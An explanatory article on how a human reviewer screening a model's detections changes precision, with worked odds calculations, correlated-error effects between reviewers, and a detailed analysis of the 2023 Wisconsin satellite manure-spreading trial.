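# Expert review of machine-learning detections: when a human filter raises precision

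## Precision, confidence scores and the effect of a second check

In expert review of machine-learning detections, a model searches more material than people could look at, such as a winter of satellite images or the footage from a network of cameras, and flags the items that seem to contain the target. An expert then checks the flagged items and rejects the wrong ones. Environmental agencies, hospitals and firms that annotate video all work this way in some form. How much the expert adds depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

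### Precision and the base rate

A detection is an item that a model has flagged as an instance of its target. It might be a patch of a satellite photograph, a box around a face or a camera frame with smoke in it. A false positive is a detection that turns out to be something else. Precision is the share of accepted detections that are real. Recall is the share of all real cases, including those the model never flagged, that are accepted. Most models give each detection a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator accepts detections that score above a chosen threshold or passes them on for review.

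Raising the confidence threshold trades recall for precision. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) describes two assistants for people who blur faces in video, both built around the same face detector. One kept every box with a score of at least 0.01, and the other kept only boxes that scored at least 0.8. The assistants also used different software to track faces from frame to frame. At the lower threshold, annotators got more of the real faces but also more boxes around nothing, while at the higher threshold they got mostly correct boxes but had to find more of the faces themselves.

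Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real cases in the material before any model or person has looked at it. Even a good model can have low precision when real cases are rare. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two small public detectors over 4,306 test images. At a threshold of 0.25, one of them, YOLOv8n, raised an alarm on 95.7% of the images with fire or smoke and 2.4% of the images without. If it had the same rates on a camera where one frame in a thousand shows a fire, then in 100,000 frames it would catch about 96 of the 100 frames with fire and raise about 2,400 false alarms on the other 99,900. Its precision would be a little under 4%, because frames without fire outnumber frames with fire by 999 to one.

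A model with low precision can still be very useful. For the Wisconsin trial described in the next section, Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* that 12% of the model's detections were real cases, compared with 0.16% of images picked at random.

### Scores that rank and scores that are calibrated

A confidence score ranks well if real cases tend to score higher than false ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen real case outscores a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

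A model is calibrated if 80% of its detections scored 0.8 are right, and likewise for other scores. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten items that all score 0.7. If seven of them are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on those ten, even though the scores don't show which seven.

A model can rank detections well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Squaring all of a calibrated model's scores leaves the ranking unchanged, but detections that are right 80% of the time now have a score of 0.64. If a fifth of a set of detections are real and the model gives every one a score of 0.2, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't rank the detections at all.

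Sandireddy's two detectors rank images almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.993 and 0.995. But at a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n misses 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and YOLOv5s misses 8.4%. To miss only 5%, an operator would need to lower the threshold to about 0.28 for YOLOv8n and 0.42 for YOLOv5s. So a score of 0.5 means different things in different models, and a user can't tell what it means in a given model without labelled examples.

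The standard way to check confidence scores against labelled examples is a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts detections into bins by score and plots the share of correct detections in each bin against the bin's average score. If accuracy falls below the average score, the model is overconfident, which Lane notes is common. The curve can look well calibrated even when the scores are not, because overconfidence on one group of items can cancel underconfidence on another in the same bin.

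Calibration also depends on the material. Suppose a fire detector is calibrated on a test set in which half the images show fire. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and since the test set started at even odds, the evidence behind that score multiplied the odds by 4. On the camera where the odds of fire are 1 to 999, the same evidence raises them to 4 to 999, a probability of about 0.4%. This assumes that fires and look-alikes appear as they did in the test. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors moved to new settings, reports that calibration often breaks when the images change, leaving scores too high or too low. Recalibration also doesn't fix the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration made the scores more accurate, but the fog still degraded the detector's ability to locate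 objects.

When scores are calibrated, an operator can use them to estimate how many detections are false. A hundred detections accepted at a score of 0.95 should contain about five false ones. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use calculations of this kind to decide which items a person should see. They also assume that the person never makes a mistake, which simplifies the algebra but doesn't help much in judging an actual reviewer.

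### Filtering, labelling and auditing

People look at images at several points in a machine-learning project, and labelling images for training is easy to confuse with screening a model's output. For *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*, Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues (2022) had people label 1,813 instances of manure spreading by drawing boxes around them so that a model could learn from them. The labellers' knowledge could affect later detections only through the model. In the field trial, state staff screened the trained model's detections and removed those that seemed wrong, so their judgement acted directly on each detection.

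An auditor draws a random sample of detections, establishes whether each one is correct, and uses the result to estimate the precision of the whole list. Unlike a filter, an audit leaves the rest of the list unchanged. A filter's pass rate alone gives no estimate of precision, because the reviewer's verdicts may be wrong. An agency that wants to know the precision of its screened list still has to check some of the detections on it against conditions on the ground.

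A filter can at best leave recall unchanged, because a reviewer who sees only the model's detections can't add the ones it missed. Xu and colleagues sort their annotators' actions into accepting a box, rejecting a box, and drawing or repairing one by hand. Rejecting a wrong box raises precision, and drawing a missing one raises recall. Some of the fires that YOLOv8n missed had a score of zero, meaning that the model had put no box on the image, so a reviewer of its output would not have seen them.

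### The odds rule

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 detections, of which 200 are real. Precision is 20%, and the odds that a detection is real are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Now a reviewer goes through them. The reviewer's likelihood ratio is the rate at which the reviewer passes real detections, divided by the rate at which the reviewer passes false ones. The effect on the pile follows at once:

odds after review = odds before review × likelihood ratio

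Review multiplies the number of real detections by their pass rate and the number of false detections by theirs. The odds, meaning the ratio of real to false detections, are therefore multiplied by the ratio of the real pass rate to the false one. Precision equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

If the reviewer passes 90% of the real detections and 15% of the false ones, 180 of the 200 real detections and 120 of the 800 false ones remain, so precision is 60%. Multiplying the original odds of 0.25 by the likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, gives odds of 1.5, which is the same 60% precision. The reviewer also rejects 20 real cases, a tenth of those the model had found.

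The likelihood ratio describes a reviewer better than the precision of the reviewer's list does, because precision depends on what the model supplied. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, explains that the same is true of medical tests, whose predictive values shift with the underlying probability of disease while their likelihood ratios do not. If the same reviewer checked the fire camera's detections, where precision was just under 4%, it would rise to about 19%. Comparing the two reviewed lists by precision would make the fire reviewer seem much worse, even though the reviewer is the same.

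That calculation assumes that reviewers keep the same pass rates when real cases become rare, which may not be true. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) notes that trials of computer aids for reading mammograms include far more cancers than a screening clinic would see, which may change how the readers behave.

If a second reviewer of the same skill checks the 300 detections that passed the first review, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, 162 real and 18 false detections remain. Precision is then 90%, and the odds that a detection is real have risen from 1.5 to 9. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) calculates how many positive results in a row a patient needs before the diagnosis reaches a chosen level of certainty. This number is the logarithm of the required increase in odds divided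 by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Getting from 20% to 99% with a ratio of 6 takes 3.3 reviews, so in practice four. Four reviewers who each pass 90% of real cases would together reject about a third of the real cases.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

This multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent, given whether a detection is true or false. For example, the second reviewer must be no more likely to accept false detections that the first accepted than those the first rejected. Balayla cautions that independence may not hold even for laboratory tests, because repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading it, may not count as a new observation. Balayla recommends a different test for the second round where one exists.

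Suppose the 800 false detections are of two kinds. Half are easy, and any reviewer passes only 5% of them. The other half are hard because they closely resemble real detections, and any reviewer passes 80% of them. (For the fire detectors, these look-alikes included a forest in fog and clouds over mountains.) Reviewers still pass 90% of the real detections. After one review, 180 real detections, 320 hard false ones and 20 easy false ones remain, and precision is about 35%. After a second review, 162 real detections, 256 hard false ones and 1 easy false one remain, and precision is about 39%.

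These reviewers pass 42.5% of false detections on average, compared with 15% in the earlier example, and their mistakes are no longer independent. The higher pass rate explains why precision after one review drops from 60% to 35%, but not why the second review adds so little. With independent mistakes at the same 42.5% rate, a second review would have raised precision to 53%. If only about 107 of the 800 false detections are hard, the average pass rate stays at the original 15%. One review then gives 60% precision, as before, but a second gives 70%, compared with the 90% it would have given if mistakes were independent.

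| False detections that one reviewer passes | Are mistakes shared? | Precision after one review | Precision after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 60% | 90% |
| 15% | Yes | 60% | 70% |
| 42.5% | No | 35% | 53% |
| 42.5% | Yes | 35% | 39% |

The single-review column doesn't show how much a second review will help. An organisation that measures one reviewer's performance and multiplies to estimate the effect of two can be badly wrong if reviewers tend to accept the same false detections, which it hasn't measured. In the example with 400 hard cases, 320 of the 340 false detections that survive the first review are hard ones. On those, a reviewer's likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, barely above 1, so a second review adds little.

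Strigini and colleagues express this effect as a formula. The chance that two checkers both fail on a case is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far those rates rise and fall together from case to case. In the example, the product is 0.425 × 0.425, which accounts for 144.5 of the 800 false detections. The covariance is 0.375 × 0.375, which accounts for another 112.5. The sum is the 257 that got through. The covariance can also be negative, when one checker is strong where the other is weak. The section on when model and reviewer together do better than either alone covers that case.

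The best numbers on how often real experts make the same errors come from breast screening, where several countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to about 3.2 million of these examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. The model assigns each mammogram a difficulty that is the same for all readers. In Sweden, a single reader flagged 3.50% of healthy women, and at least one of two randomly paired readers flagged 4.74%. If the readers had erred independently, the pair would have flagged close to 7%. So when one reader raised a false alarm, the other did too about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives 62% for England and 37% for Norway, whereas independent errors would give roughly 3.5% to 5%.

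These percentages probably overstate the shared difficulty somewhat, because a radiologist who can see a colleague's verdict may follow it, and Gommers and colleagues had no record of which readers worked blind. But a reader who follows a colleague also repeats that colleague's errors, and an office where the second reviewer can see the first one's notes has the same problem.

When two checks tend to make the same errors, the second helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Software engineers found such shared errors in 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarises the theory that followed, which attributes the shared failures to inputs that are hard for everyone, however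 separately people work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. How much shared errors reduce the benefit of a second check varies a good deal from one task to another.

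If both checkers find the same items hard, the obvious remedy is a different kind of checker. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this on vision models that had to click on the right spot in an image. A second call to the same model repeated between 64% and 83% of its errors. After the models had zoomed in on the target, another call to the same model caught 40% to 50% of the remaining errors, while a call to a different model caught 68% to 78%.

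The evidence from text is less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model being more capable rather than from combining two models.

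Two checks can be called independent and still share a source of error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes a satellite catalogue whose two verification routes imported the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. Someone found the errors by going back to the data and reading the source's own documentation, which provided information that neither route contained.

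### The fair comparison: a stricter threshold

A stricter threshold also raises precision, at no cost, so a rise from 20% to 60% is not by itself a strong case for hiring a reviewer. Tightening the threshold is itself a filter, and its likelihood ratio can be calculated from Sandireddy's results. When the threshold was set so that YOLOv8n missed 1% of the fire and smoke images, the detector raised a false alarm on 9.2% of the clean ones. When it was set to miss 10%, the false alarm rate fell to 1.3%. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one therefore keeps about 91% of the real detections and about 14% of the false ones.

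Those are almost exactly the pass rates of the reviewer in the 1,000-detection example. An agency that ran this detector at the loose setting and paid such a reviewer could have achieved nearly the same gain in precision by raising the confidence threshold instead.

The reviewer compares better if the agency starts elsewhere on the same curve, at the setting that misses 5%. Tightening from there to the 10% setting keeps about 95% of the real detections but more than half of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, well below a reviewer's ratio of 6. In general, raising the threshold first removes low-scoring false positives while losing few real detections, but it then becomes less effective because the remaining false positives have high scores. A person who recognises fog can reject it at any score, but a threshold strict enough to remove one YOLOv8n false alarm, which scored 0.80,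 would also have removed a great many real fires.

A reviewer's precision should be compared with that of the model alone at a stricter threshold. If the number of real cases is known, the right threshold is the one at which the model would keep as many of them as the reviewer kept. If it isn't known, which is common in field work, the right threshold is the one at which the model would pass as many detections as the reviewer passed. *From Seeing to Reporting* applies the same principle to its second models. The different model set more items aside as doubtful, and any checker that sets more aside will catch more errors, so the paper also compares the different model with the repeat call at an equal share of accepted items. For GPT-6.1, with 93.1% of items accepted either way, the different model caught 9 of 23 errors and the repeat call caught 6. A difference of three errors is weak evidence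 of an advantage, but without the matching it would be impossible to tell how much of the advantage came from strictness alone.

Using the model's raw output as the baseline overstates the gain from human review, but people often use it because it needs no extra work. In Wisconsin, staff screening left 123 detections for field follow-up, of which 64 (52%) were real, compared with 12% of everything the model sent. Part of that roughly fourfold gain could have come from the model's confidence scores alone, because about 35% of the detections scored above 0.8 were real even without staff screening.

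## The Wisconsin manure-spreading trial

In February and March 2023, two organisations in Wisconsin used the same model to look for manure on winter fields. At the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (WDNR), the state's environmental regulator, office staff screened the model's detections before anyone investigated them. The Environmental Law and Policy Center (ELPC), an advocacy group, sent volunteers to unscreened detections. Rothbacher and colleagues, who supplied the detections to both, could therefore compare a screened list with an unscreened one, although the lists also differed in other ways.

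### The rule and the model

Manure fertilises growing crops, but in winter no crop takes up the nutrients, and manure on frozen ground tends to run off into streams and groundwater. Wisconsin therefore restricts winter spreading by its largest livestock farms, known as concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs), which have at least 1,000 "animal units", equivalent to 714 dairy cows. In February and March, a CAFO generally may not spread liquid manure, or spread solid manure on frozen or snow-covered fields, unless the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (WDNR) approves an emergency. Smaller farms are mostly exempt. To find violations, WDNR relies largely on complaints and the farms' own reports. Its staff told the researchers that complaints usually reveal one or two winter violations a year.

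The researchers used YOLOv5, a general-purpose object detector, which they had trained further on labelled images of manure spreading. It works on colour satellite images with three-metre pixels. At that resolution, manure on snow appears as a dark patch or a set of streaks, and the model draws a box around each suspected patch. During the trial, the researchers aimed to run the model twice a week on new images of the land around known CAFOs. They processed 40,995 images.

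*Poopspotting*, Goldstein's report for Wisconsin Watch, follows one detection from the satellite to the farm. A dairy farmer with more than 1,300 cows had spread about 56 tons of bedding and manure on a frozen alfalfa field. The researchers sent the image to WDNR, where an employee thought it worth pursuing and passed it to a colleague in a nearby city. By the time the agency contacted the farmer, who admitted the mistake, the farmer had forgotten about the spreading.

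### Accuracy in testing and in the field

The model had looked much more accurate in testing. The abstract of *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* gives it a PR AUC of 0.93, and the results table gives 0.94. PR AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a perfect model scores 1. It averages precision over all levels of recall, so it doesn't give the precision at any one threshold. But the paper also reports F-scores, which combine precision and recall with different weights, at a threshold of 0.5. These scores imply that about 95% of the images the model flagged showed spreading, and that it flagged about 63% of the images that showed any.

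In the field, at the same threshold, WDNR confirmed 12% of detections.

The two percentages measure different things. In the test, the researchers counted an image as correct if it contained spreading anywhere, even if the model's box was in the wrong place. When they tested whether the model could identify separate spreading events, PR AUC fell to 0.63. They had also filtered their images for cloud, clarity and snow cover. The model depends on snow for contrast, but the winter of 2023 had less snow than usual. The test labels also came from people looking at the same kind of satellite image, so if both the labellers and the model mistook a dark patch for spreading, the test would have counted the detection as correct.

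Precision had already dropped before the 2023 trial. The researchers ran the model on new images from February and March 2022 and checked a sample of its detections by eye. They judged 20% of detections scored between 0.25 and 0.5 to be real events, 32% of those between 0.5 and 0.75, and 61% of those above 0.75. In the 2023 ground checks, both partners confirmed about 35% of detections scored above 0.8 and less than 10% of those between 0.5 and 0.6. The scores still ranked detections well but were far too high as probabilities.

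### Two ways of following up

WDNR received only detections that scored above 0.5 and lay on fields where a CAFO had permission to spread manure at other times of year. The researchers chose 0.5 after a trial run on the previous winter's detections, from which staff learned how much work the screening would take and how many false positives they could tolerate. The central office then reviewed each detection and forwarded those that seemed more likely than not to be manure. According to Goldstein, one employee, Ben Uvaas, did this screening.

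The detections that passed went to regional specialists who already worked with the farms. These specialists visited fields, checked records and contacted CAFOs, smaller farms and landowners. Their time was scarce, as Investigate Midwest reports that the state is allotted 15.5 such positions and that departures have left some unfilled. Each false positive the central office removed saved a specialist a phone call or a drive.

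ELPC recruited 15 volunteers. After each run of the model, the researchers picked the five highest-scoring detections within 25 km of each volunteer, whether or not a CAFO had permission to use the field. The volunteers drove about 4,300 miles and spent 175 hours on their visits. They made 90% of the visits within a day of ELPC receiving the detection. They had to stay on public roads, and at about a quarter of the sites they couldn't see the field.

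| | ELPC (unscreened) | WDNR (screened) |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 536 | 533 |
| Followed up | 383 | 123 |
| Field visible from the road | 284 | Not applicable |
| Manure confirmed | 93 | 64 |
| Confirmed, as a share of detections received | 17% | 12% |
| Confirmed, as a share of follow-ups | 24% | 52% |
| Confirmed, as a share of visible fields | 33% | Not applicable |

The trial's main results are the two WDNR percentages, 12% before screening and 52% after. The 52% figure is fairly reliable because specialists investigated all 123 detections it is based on. The 12% figure depends on Rothbacher and colleagues' assumption that none of the 410 uninvestigated detections showed manure.

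ELPC's rate also depends on whether the denominator includes fields that volunteers couldn't see. The 33% rate excludes them, since they weren't necessarily clean. If hidden fields were much like visible ones, 33% is the best estimate of the precision of ELPC's unscreened list.

### What the screening removed

Most of the false positives were dark objects against snow, including hedges, stands of trees, corn stubble, a solar installation, and cover crops exposed by melting snow. The volunteers' reports, published as *land-app-trial / elpc_responses_clean.csv*, describe more false positives from the dry runs and the first days of February. One volunteer found a dense stand of conifers, another found a store of bagged forage, and a third looked up the location on a map and saw that it was an island.

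WDNR staff told the researchers that summer satellite images were particularly useful. Hedges, trees, buildings and roads are still there in July, so a reviewer who compares a winter detection with a summer image of the same spot can reject these in seconds. Summer images presumably help less with things that change with the season. Winter corn stubble appears as a corn field in a July image, and Goldstein reports that waste feed and ploughed ground, both legal in winter, also caused false detections. Some of these probably account for the 59 false positives that passed the screen.

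Rothbacher and colleagues write that an expert may be able to filter "false negatives" out of the model's detections. They must mean false positives, since a false negative is a real case the model did not flag.

### Screening compared with a stricter threshold

If every rejected detection was false, the staff accepted all 64 real detections and only 59 of the 469 false ones. Their likelihood ratio would then be about 8, higher than that of the hypothetical reviewer in the previous section, and one round of review would have raised precision from 12% to 52%.

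A threshold of 0.8 without screening would have given a precision of only about 35%, but a fair comparison requires a threshold that selects exactly 123 detections, and 0.8 may not. A stricter threshold would also have discarded every real case with a low score, some of which the staff found. Few low-scoring detections passed the screen, but specialists confirmed them as often as the high-scoring ones, so the score no longer helped predict which detections were real after screening. The next section explains why.

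Staff screened every detection that scored above 0.5, including those with the highest scores. Sending the highest-scoring detections straight to the specialists would have been a mistake in this trial, because nearly two out of three detections above 0.8 went unconfirmed. Among detections that passed the screen, specialists confirmed more than half at every score level.

### Were the rejected detections really false?

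The assumption that staff rejected only false positives is unlikely to be exactly right, and the trial allows a small check. The researchers sent 57 detections to both partners, so ELPC's volunteers visited some fields that WDNR had not followed up.

| | ELPC visited | ELPC did not visit |
|---|---|---|
| WDNR followed up | 5 detections: WDNR confirmed 4, ELPC 3 | 14 detections: WDNR confirmed 6 |
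| WDNR did not follow up | 24 detections: ELPC found manure at 8 | 14 detections: nobody checked |

WDNR followed up 19 of the 57 fields and confirmed 10. Of the 38 it did not follow up, ELPC visited 24 and reported manure at eight. So at least 18 of the 57 were real cases, and WDNR's process kept 10 of them. If manure was as common in the 14 fields that nobody checked as in the 24 that ELPC visited, another four or five had it, and the process kept 10 of about 23 real cases.

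Rothbacher and colleagues use this overlap to compare what the two organisations saw. The organisations agreed in four of the five cases that both followed up. In the fifth, WDNR confirmed manure but the volunteer reported a snow-covered field, and fresh snow may have hidden the manure by then. The same numbers also suggest that the screening was much weaker than the headline result implies. On the scaled-up count, staff passed 44% of the real detections and 26% of the false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7 instead of 8. On these 57 detections, screening raised precision from about 40% to 53%.

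A cruder comparison also gives a low figure. Working from an unscreened list, ELPC's volunteers found manure on 33% of the fields they could see. WDNR's specialists used a screened list and found it at 52% of the sites they followed up. An increase from 33% to 52% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The lists aren't equivalent, because ELPC's included fields without CAFO permission and some detections that scored below 0.5. Even so, both checks give figures far below 8.

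The overlap of 24 fields is a small and unrepresentative sample. Eight of the 24 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 53%. A detection reached both partners only if it was close to a volunteer and among the highest-scoring ones nearby, and high-scoring detections are more often real. The detections that WDNR rejected elsewhere in the state therefore probably included a smaller share of real cases. If a third of all 410 rejected detections had been real, the staff would have missed about 137 events, but the overlap can't support that estimate.

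The volunteers could also be wrong. On their form, they reported whether they saw manure on the field, not whether someone had spread it there. In the published reports, one volunteer answered yes for a manure pit and another for a pasture where beef cattle had left the manure. Volunteers could just as plausibly miss manure that had been spread, since new snow can cover it and they may not see the relevant corner of a field from the road.

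Both partners confirmed about 35% of detections scored above 0.8, but this is weak support for the researchers' assumption. If WDNR's staff had rejected many real cases, its rate should have been lower than ELPC's. But ELPC's 35% seems to count hidden fields as having no manure. Volunteers found manure on 33% of all the fields they could see, and much less often at low scores, so the rate for visible fields at high scores must have been well above 33%. Correcting for the quarter of fields that were hidden would raise ELPC's rate to about 47%, so WDNR's staff could still have rejected many real cases.

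WDNR's staff may not have rejected all 38 of the detections that they didn't follow up. Stanford RegLab's *Land application field trial data* (2024), the public dataset from the trial, describes WDNR's responses as a preliminary judgement on each image, followed by the result of an investigation if the image looked like spreading. That implies that a detection without an investigation had failed the screen. Goldstein's figures, which come from a spreadsheet that the agency released, are less exact. They show 582 detections, of which Uvaas removed about 75% and staff investigated 121. If he removed exactly 75%, about 145 detections passed the screen and staff did not investigate about 24 of them. But "about 75%" may be a rounded 79%, in which case staff investigated every detection that passed. If some detections passed the screen but were not investigated, part of the loss in the overlap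 came from a lack of follow-up rather than from bad judgement at the screen.

Despite these doubts, the direction of the error is clear, because any real case among the rejected detections puts the model's own precision above 12%. Counting only the eight that ELPC found would raise it to 13.5%, and the true figure is probably higher. The 35% for WDNR's detections above 0.8 is also a minimum for the same reason, so screening's advantage over a stricter threshold was smaller than it appears. The 52% after screening doesn't change. Screening probably did improve the list, but by less than the fourfold rise suggests, and it removed real cases that the headline figure doesn't reflect.

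### Images that nobody reviewed

The comparison with random images rests on a similar assumption. Rothbacher and colleagues put the base rate at 0.16%, which is the 64 confirmed events divided by all 40,995 images. This treats every image that they didn't send to WDNR as free of manure. They also report that a detection was 77 times as likely to be real as a random image was to show spreading. That ratio is the number of images divided by the number of detections (40,995/533), so it would have been the same whether specialists had confirmed ten events or four hundred.

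Some of the other images almost certainly showed manure. In the hand-checked sample from 2022, spreading appeared in about 4% of the images where the model had detected nothing. That is only about five images out of 120, from a different winter and from smaller areas close to the farms. If the rate had been the same in 2023, the model's advantage over random selection would have been about threefold.

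The volunteers also happened upon 34 cases of spreading while driving to a detection or during their daily routines. Two of these were detections that had scored too low for follow-up. Another 14 were outside the area that the model searched, and five reports were too vague to place on a map. The remaining 13 were inside the search area, but the model had missed them. When the researchers rechecked the satellite images, they could see manure in only one of the 13 cases. They often couldn't see it in the others because the image was poor or missing. Even a perfect reviewer of the model's output would have missed all 13, and a better model using the same images would still have missed most of them.

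### Manure and violations

WDNR wanted to find farms that were breaking the law, and even the 52% overstates how often the detections led to one. Of the 64 confirmed cases, the agency judged only 11 to be violations. It attributed 23 to smaller farms, which the ban doesn't cover, and accepted that in another 27 the farmers had spread the manure before 1 February. The last three complied on technicalities.

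The researchers checked the claims about dates against older satellite images. Of the 27 cases, 11 clearly dated from before February and seven from between 30 January and 1 February. Four were unclear, and the other five appeared to date from February after all. If CAFOs without an exemption were responsible for all five, there were 16 violations instead of 11. The claims about smaller farms were harder to check in satellite images, but the specialists had local knowledge. One visited a field, saw solid manure and knew that the only CAFO in the area produced liquid manure.

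Goldstein's count from the agency's spreadsheet is slightly different, with 30 cases of spreading in February and March, nine of them violations, and another 22 cases in which staff never determined whether anyone had broken the law. On either count, violations were a small minority of what the model and the staff had correctly identified as manure.

The model could not distinguish legal from illegal spreading and gave both almost the same confidence scores. The boxes around violations were about twice as large on average, but with 11 cases and a wide spread of sizes, the difference may be due to chance. An office reviewer has much the same problem, because a photograph of a field doesn't show how many cows its owner keeps. Dates are easier to establish, and Rothbacher and colleagues suggest that better use of image sequences could exclude detections of manure spread before February.

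Eleven violations was still several times the usual number for a winter. This didn't surprise Uvaas, because staff had spent so much time looking, and he told Goldstein that he didn't think "the juice is worth the squeeze". His colleagues also doubted that the agency should adopt the model unless it could distinguish legal from illegal spreading, though some thought repeating the exercise every few years would remind farmers of the rules.

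ELPC was more enthusiastic. It wanted to document all winter spreading, including legal spreading, because manure from a farm just under the size limit also pollutes streams. By that standard, 52% of the 123 screened detections were correct. If only violations count, 11 of the 123 were correct, a precision of 9%, and the model's original 533 detections had a precision of about 2%.

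## Why confidence scores can stop predicting accuracy after screening

In the Wisconsin trial, the model's confidence score predicted which detections were real before staff screened them, but not afterward. The higher precision after screening doesn't explain this change, which Rothbacher and colleagues present as evidence of the value of expert review. A reviewer can remove most of the false positives and still leave high-scoring detections far more reliable than low-scoring ones.

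### The odds at each score

The odds rule applies to any group of detections, including a group with the same score. If the reviewer passes a share a(s) of the real detections at score s and a share b(s) of the false ones, then

odds(real | s, passed) = odds(real | s) × a(s) / b(s)

where the vertical bar means "given". If the ratio a/b is the same at every score, screening multiplies all the odds by the same number, and high-scoring detections keep their advantage. The score stops predicting accuracy only if a/b rises as the original odds fall, in exact inverse proportion. If a/b rises more slowly than that, some of the relationship survives. If it rises faster, the relationship reverses, and the low-scoring detections on the screened list become the more reliable ones.

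If 8% of detections at the low end of the Wisconsin scores were real and 35% at the high end, the odds before screening were 0.087 and 0.54. After screening, about 52% of the detections in each group were real, which is odds of 1.08. The staff's likelihood ratio must therefore have been about 12.5 for low-scoring detections and about 2 for high-scoring ones. With a constant ratio of 5, 30% of the low-scoring detections and 73% of the high-scoring ones would have been real after screening. With a constant ratio of 8, the average implied by the trial's totals, the shares would have been 41% and 81%.

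The 8% and 35% count every rejected detection as false, so they could make the score look more informative than it was if staff mostly rejected low-scoring detections. But ELPC's volunteers found a similar pattern on an unscreened list, so the staff's choices can't be the whole explanation. After a correction for fields hidden from the road, ELPC's rates are at most about 13% for low-scoring detections and about 47% for high-scoring ones. Raising those rates to 52% takes ratios of at least 7 and about 1.2, respectively. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that screening hardly improved precision among high-scoring detections. On either set of figures, the staff's ratio was roughly six times as high for low-scoring detections as for high-scoring ones.

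### Possible explanations

WDNR's staff forwarded a detection if it seemed more likely than not to be manure. Applying the same threshold to every detection tends to even out accuracy across confidence scores among those forwarded. A detection with an 8% chance of being manure needs other evidence that multiplies its odds by 11.5 to reach even odds, while one with a 35% chance needs a factor of only 1.9. A faint patch would therefore pass only with strong supporting evidence, while a bold patch would pass unless there was evidence against it. This can happen even if the reviewer doesn't see the score, because whatever lowered a patch's score may also make a person unsure.

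Screening could remove most of the gap in accuracy between low-scoring and high-scoring detections. Suppose the reviewer's other evidence adds up to a number that follows a bell curve, with an average 1.5 standard deviations higher for real detections than for false ones. Suppose also that the reviewer weighs the score and the other evidence correctly, and passes whatever is more likely real than not. At low scores, the reviewer will pass 19% of real detections and about 1% of false ones. At high scores, the reviewer will pass 63% of real detections and about 12% of false ones. The screened list is then 66% real at low scores and 74% real at high scores.

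Those percentages are well above 52% because everything this reviewer passes has at least an even chance of being real. WDNR's staff probably overrated some detections or passed doubtful ones. If they effectively passed anything with a true chance above 30%, the same calculation gives 48% and 62%.

Another possibility is that low-scoring false positives were easier to spot. A model that scores images by how much they look like manure will give high scores to the most convincing look-alikes, which are also hard for people to tell apart from the real thing. If staff passed every real detection, as Rothbacher and colleagues assume, the ratios of 12.5 and 2 mean that they passed 8% of the false detections at low scores and half of those at high scores. This explanation doesn't require the reviewer to apply any particular rule, but it would make equal rates something of a coincidence.

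A nearly perfect reviewer would also make scores less predictive of accuracy, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With a constant ratio of 100, low-scoring detections would end up 90% real and high-scoring ones 98%. This explanation doesn't fit Wisconsin, where nearly half of the detections that passed were false.

| Reviewer | Real after screening, low scores | Real after screening, high scores |
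|---|---|---|
| No screening | 8% | 35% |
| Constant ratio of 5 | 30% | 73% |
| Constant ratio of 8 | 41% | 81% |
| One bar, at a true chance of 50% | 66% | 74% |
| One bar, at a true chance of 30% | 48% | 62% |
| Constant ratio of 100 | 90% | 98% |
| Wisconsin, approximately | 52% | 52% |

Finally, the flat pattern may be partly due to chance. Rothbacher and colleagues write that the relationship "disappears entirely" after screening, but also that relatively few low-scoring detections reached the field staff. If there were ten and five were real, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 19% to 81%. That range includes every low-score figure in the table except those for the first and last hypothetical reviewers (8% and 90%). Even if the true rate were 30%, five or more of ten would be real about 15% of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation at high scores, where there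 were more follow-ups and a constant ratio predicts 73% or more.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Visiting a random sample of rejected detections at each score would provide the most useful data, because it would give a(s) and b(s) separately. If the staff applied the same standard to every detection, the sample should show that they rejected a much larger share of the real detections at low scores than at high ones (81% against 37% in the bell-curve calculation). If the low-scoring false positives were easier to spot, the share of real detections rejected should be about the same at every score.

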